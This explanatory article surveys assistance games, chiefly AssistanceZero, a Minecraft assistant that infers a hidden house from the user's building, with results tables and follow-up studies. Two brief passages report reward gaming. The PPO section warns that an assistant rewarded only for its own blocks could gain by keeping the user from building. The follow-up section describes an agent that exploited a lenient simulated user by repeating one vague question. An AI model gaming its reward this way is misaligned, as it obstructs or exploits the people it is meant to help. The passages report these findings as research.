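The penalty for questions is the hardest part of the benchmark to apply to real conversation. Bila and colleagues acknowledge that it is fixed and announced, while the burden of asking a person varies and is often hidden. The benchmark penalizes a question equally whether the answer is one word or a long explanation, and it does not penalize waiting. Nemotron-3, running on a small computer of the kind built into robots, averaged 59 seconds per request, and a question can add a second request. A lighter setting cut the average to 19.7 seconds, with 95.6% of structures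 correct. A person might mind the extra wait more than typing a one-word answer such as "yellow".

The benchmark also doesn't let the builder repair mistakes. A build with one wrong block loses as many points as one with every block wrong, although most of the full program's failures were near misses. The program's average block F1 was 0.987 over all structures, which works out to about 0.76 for the incorrect ones. In the human games, the architect would have typed a correction and the builder would have moved a block or two.

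The break-even probability would fall from 0.75 to 0.17 if the architect could correct any wrong build for a 6-point deduction, slightly more than the 5 points deducted for a question, and the structure then earned its 10 points. A guess would be worth 10 − 6(1 − p) points, and a question with a reliable answer would still be worth 5. Even with Lisa, guessing would then be better than asking, at 6 points against 5.

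## AssistanceZero: inferring the structure by watching the user build

In the experiments so far, the builder learned about the target structure mainly from words. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the user and the assistant cannot send each other messages. They build in the same area, but only the user sees the target. The assistant has to infer the structure from what the user builds and breaks, and it cannot ask questions when unsure.

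### Two players, one reward

This setting is an assistance game, in which a human and an assistant act in a shared world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The idea goes back to Fern and colleagues (2014) and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

In symbols, each step brings a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the world state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ is the hidden goal. The human chooses actions knowing s and θ. The assistant knows only the history of the game. The aim is to find the assistant that maximises the expected total

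J = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. Laidlaw and colleagues set it to 0.95 per step, so a reward that comes 14 steps later is worth about half.

In their Minecraft version, θ is a house. The reward for a step is the fall in edit distance, the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current blocks into the target. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, whichever player makes it. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but its text gives the signs this way.)

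Without the discount, every finished house would earn the same total, however much of the work the user did, because a wrong block loses a point and removing it earns the point back. The discount gives the assistant a reason to finish the house sooner, but the reward includes no separate penalty for the user's effort.

The building area is 11 × 10 × 10 cells, with nine kinds of block in unlimited supply. The target houses come from an earlier project in which people built any house they liked. They measure at most 9 × 8 × 8 cells, some of the larger ones having been shrunk to fit. The researchers estimate that there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible targets, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

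### Predicting the target and looking ahead

At each step, the assistant's neural network reads the history of the game, including the block in each cell, the positions of both players, and which player last changed each cell, so it can distinguish the user's work from the assistant's. It predicts the target (as a probability for each type of block in every cell) and the user's next action. It also produces a first ranking of the assistant's possible actions and estimates the reward still to come.

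The assistant then looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess, uses to choose its moves. AlphaZero can simulate a chess game exactly because it knows the rules. An assistant can't, because the user's next move and the reward both depend on the hidden house, so it uses its predictions instead. In each simulation it

1. picks a promising action for itself,
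2. draws an action for the user from the predicted ones,
3. works out the resulting blocks, and
4. scores the step by averaging the reward over the predicted targets.

It repeats this 100 times per action in training and 20 times in play, then favours the action that the search tried most often.

The search treats even the simulated user's actions as evidence about the intended structure. When it simulates the user placing a block, it scores that block against the structure the network would predict given that placement.

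### One house, from the ground to the roof

This example uses an invented house, seven cells by six, with stone walls three blocks high. The game follows three examples that Laidlaw and colleagues filmed in their study, but the probabilities here are made up.

Before the user's first move, the house could have almost any shape and material. A block with probability p of being right has an expected immediate reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 0.5. No block is that likely yet, so the assistant waits or walks closer. The threshold is lower than the 0.75 in *Build What I Mean*, where the alternative to guessing was to ask a question for a fixed penalty, whereas here the alternative is to wait, which takes time.

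The user now digs up the 22 ground cells along the outline. Most houses have a floor, so the assistant might give each of the 20 cells inside the outline a 95% chance of being part of the floor. The assistant digs them out without knowing anything about the walls.

The user lays a few stones, and the assistant continues the wall around and upwards. After three rows it is less certain. Suppose it gives four rows a probability of 0.6 and three rows 0.4, and so adds a fourth row. The user breaks one of the 22 extra blocks. If the walls should be three high, a user might do that on any given move with a probability of 0.2. If they should be four high, the user would do it only by accident or to make a window, say with a probability of 0.01. The new probability of three rows is

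0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.93

and the assistant breaks the other 21 blocks.

AssistanceZero's network approximates this reasoning by learning from many games to predict the target, without using such a formula. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a robot that does update explicit probabilities after each human action, in a block-building game with two possible target shapes. The robot has to know how likely each action would be under each goal, so what it can infer from a placement depends on the human's whole strategy.

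The assistant also treats a lack of correction as evidence. With the same figures, if the user makes ten more moves and leaves the fourth row standing, the probability that they want three rows falls from 0.4 to 0.07. This is sensible if the user has seen the row, but if they are busy on the far side of the house, the assistant becomes more confident in a mistake they haven't noticed.

Once the user has placed enough of the roof to show its form, the assistant can finish it while the user works elsewhere. But the walls and roof don't show where coloured decorative blocks will go, so the assistant does best to leave those to the user.

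The timing of help also matters in simpler games. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches a person trying to bring together two blocks of particular colours. Late help saves little, but a helper that starts on the wrong pair sets the task back considerably when it has to switch.

### A simulated user to practise on

The assistant needs thousands of games to learn this, far more than people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues built a simulated user to train it with. They recorded five people playing 18 games, half alone and half with an experienced player helping, and tested eight simulated users against the recordings. The table shows four. The first column gives the average negative log-likelihood of people's moves when they built alone (lower is better).

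| Simulated user | Error in predicting real moves | House finished after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by trial and error (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitates, then searches | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | n/a | 25% | 80% | 95% |

Simulated users trained only to earn reward built much faster than people and made moves that people rarely make. Pure imitation predicted single moves best, but its small errors added up over a game and it fell behind. A method called piKL, which adds search to imitation, produced a simulated user that built at about human speed.

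The user an assistant trained with affected how useful it became. The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight users and tested every assistant with all eight. Building alone, the users needed a median of 241 placements and removals. An assistant trained with the PPO user lowered that to 227, and one trained with the piKL user lowered it to 182. The fast PPO user, though, needed more actions with every assistant (at least 401) than alone (389), so an assistant can hinder someone who builds in an unfamiliar way.

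Training ran for 500 rounds, each with 256 parallel games of 64 steps, for a total of about 8.2 million steps. After each round, the software adjusted the network to better predict the true house and the user's next action, and moved it towards the actions that the search had preferred. The network tended to lean towards the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting from its earlier predictions. The assistant's share of the building fell from 25.2% to 18.1% without the penalty, and to zero without a memory of earlier steps.

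### Results with simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard method that learns directly from reward without separately predicting the goal or running a search. They also tested two assistants that learn from examples. One learned to predict a user's next action without seeing the user's goal, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The other was a copy of the first, fine-tuned to imitate the experienced helper in the researchers' recordings. All the test houses were new to the assistants.

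| Simulated user | Assistant | House finished | User's placements and removals | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | n/a |
| Imitation | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | PPO, best adjusted version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation with search | None | 90.0% | 245 | n/a |
| Imitation with search | Predicts the user's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
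| Imitation with search | Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation with search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the imitation user took 21% fewer actions and still got further with the house, and the user with search took 27% fewer. The assistant built about a quarter of the house in both cases. (For the last row, the margin of error in the number of actions is ±11, compared with ±4 in the rows above it, so it probably rests on fewer games, and the small gain in completion may be chance.)

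PPO failed because an untrained assistant places nearly every block wrong and loses a point for each mistake, so early in training it learns to build nothing. The best of the adjusted versions rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. This made it act more, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by keeping the user from building.

The assistants that learned from examples probably had a different problem. When a user is halfway through building a wall, any of a dozen stones could come next, so no single action is very likely, and an assistant that acts only when confident of the next action does little. An assistant that predicts the finished house can be nearly certain that all twelve stones belong there. The assistant that imitated an expert had only nine recorded games to learn from and might have done better with more, though the researchers tried 540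 combinations of training settings to get the most out of them.

AssistanceZero built 27.3% of the house without search during play and 27.0% with it, so the trained network no longer needed the search.

### Sixteen people, five builds each

The human study had 16 participants, each with a different house to build, shown as a transparent blueprint over the game. Each participant built their house once alone for practice, then four more times in random order: alone, with the assistant that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. Laidlaw and colleagues note that none of the assistants, including the human one, had seen the houses before. Participants did not know which assistant they had, or whether the three differed.

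After each round, they rated how helpful the assistant had been on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates an expert | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Experienced human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

AssistanceZero's rating of 3.1 was closer to the human's than to the imitator's. But it is only in the middle of the scale, and Laidlaw and colleagues call the gap to the human sizeable.

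Participants also needed significantly fewer placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone. The researchers show the size of this reduction only in a chart, so the most exact published figures are still the 21% and 27% for simulated users. The significance test was one-sided at the 5% level, which is fairly lenient but reasonable when the prediction is that an assistant helps.

The count includes blocks that participants removed because the assistant had misplaced them, so the saving is net of these corrections. The paper doesn't give the number of mistakes corrected, but it reports participants' comments. They were impressed that the assistant would break several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two themselves, and they found the imitator no help at all.

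### A wrong block in place of a question

In the invented house, the assistant could not ask "how high are the walls?" It built a fourth row instead, and the user corrected it by breaking a block. The mistake took 22 unneeded placements and 22 removals, but the user made only one of those 44 moves. A typed question would have avoided those moves, but the user would have had to stop, read it and type "three".

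Human builders in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus also guessed and then fixed their mistakes, but their architects had to correct them in words, which could also be ambiguous. A user who can build corrects the assistant by doing a small part of the job, such as removing a misplaced block. This shows the assistant exactly which cell is wrong and takes no extra effort, since the block had to be removed anyway.

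A wrong guess does little harm here for two reasons. First, it can be undone. Blocks are unlimited and break at once, so a mistake wastes only time. If blocks were scarce or glued in place, a wrong fourth row would be a loss, and asking a question would be worth more. Second, the structure is of a familiar kind. Houses tend to have walls of even height, so one broken block is strong evidence about the whole wall. In a structure without such regularities, it would be evidence about only one cell and leave the other 21 in doubt.

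The assistant can also misread a correction. A user who breaks a stone in the top row may want a window there. If the assistant then tears down the whole row, the user has to rebuild it or wait for the assistant to fix its mistake. The assistant could wait for a second broken block before acting, but then the user would have to remove one more block.

The experiment doesn't measure the effort of watching the assistant. To correct a wall, the user first has to notice the mistake, which means checking the assistant's work while also building. Counts of placements and removals don't capture this effort, and neither does the training reward. The questionnaire came closer by asking participants whether they wanted the assistant to be more or less active, whether they could predict what it would do, and whether they preferred building with it to building alone. Laidlaw and colleagues chart these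 answers but do not discuss them in detail.

### How far the results reach

The study of sixteen people and sixteen houses shows that AssistanceZero helps more than the imitator, which received much lower ratings, but it is too small to estimate how much AssistanceZero helps people of different skill levels.

Having each person build the same house five times was convenient because it allowed comparisons within each person, and the random order kept practice from favouring one condition. But participants already knew the house in every round that counted, so they may have built in a steadier, more predictable order than someone seeing it for the first time, which would make their intent easier to infer. The blueprint also fixed the goal, so Laidlaw and colleagues did not test what happens when people design a house while building it. Those people may change their minds, and a block broken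 late in the game could then reflect a new wish rather than an old mistake.

The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the results show that the assistant can handle new houses but don't show that it could help with a bridge or with the abstract shapes of the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. The simulated user it trained with was also based on only five people.

No version of the game included messages, so the study did not test whether asking about the height of the walls would have saved the user more effort than guessing it. Laidlaw and colleagues expect an assistance game with language to encourage questions, because the assistant would benefit from resolving its uncertainty. They sketch such a game for chat assistants, in which messages are the actions, one language model plays the user, and another judges whether the user's hidden task was completed.

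### Follow-up work

Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes the most direct successor in Minecraft, an open-source assistant with the same setup that retrains on a recording of each game its user plays. That could address the problem of basing the simulated user on five people. The company explains the method but reports no test of whether the retrained assistants help more, and it now lists the project among those it no longer actively maintains. Gensyn says a companion tool for programming applies the same idea, learning from whether the user edits, deletes or keeps the code it wrote.

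*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies games of many rounds in which an assistant sees each of a human's actions but never the preference behind it. It proves basic limits on what the pair can learn when the setting adapts to them.

Other researchers have trained chat assistants in much the way Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a simulated user with a hidden intent talks to the assistant for up to five turns, and judges who know the intent score the conversation. The simulated user matters as much when the assistant asks questions as it did when the assistant placed blocks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that a cooperative simulated user would answer even "Is there any additional information you would like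 to provide?" by revealing the next part of its goal, and the agent soon asked little else. The trainers had to switch to a stricter simulated user that did not reward vague questions.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds a penalty that AssistanceZero leaves out. It models conversation as an assistance game in which the assistant may ask or act, and it subtracts a penalty, which the user can adjust, for each question the user reads, each answer the user writes and each wrong piece of help the user receives. With this rule, an assistant in the invented house could compare the penalty for asking about the walls with the penalty for adding a fourth row that the user has to notice and correct.

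*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) studies a building task in which a person and a robot exchange messages and take turns assembling nine coloured pieces in a space of 4 × 4 × 4 cells. Each sees a flat picture of the finished structure from their own side, and the structure has to match both pictures. Because the robot holds half of the information, it has to share what it knows as well as ask questions, unlike an assistant helping a user who alone knows the target.
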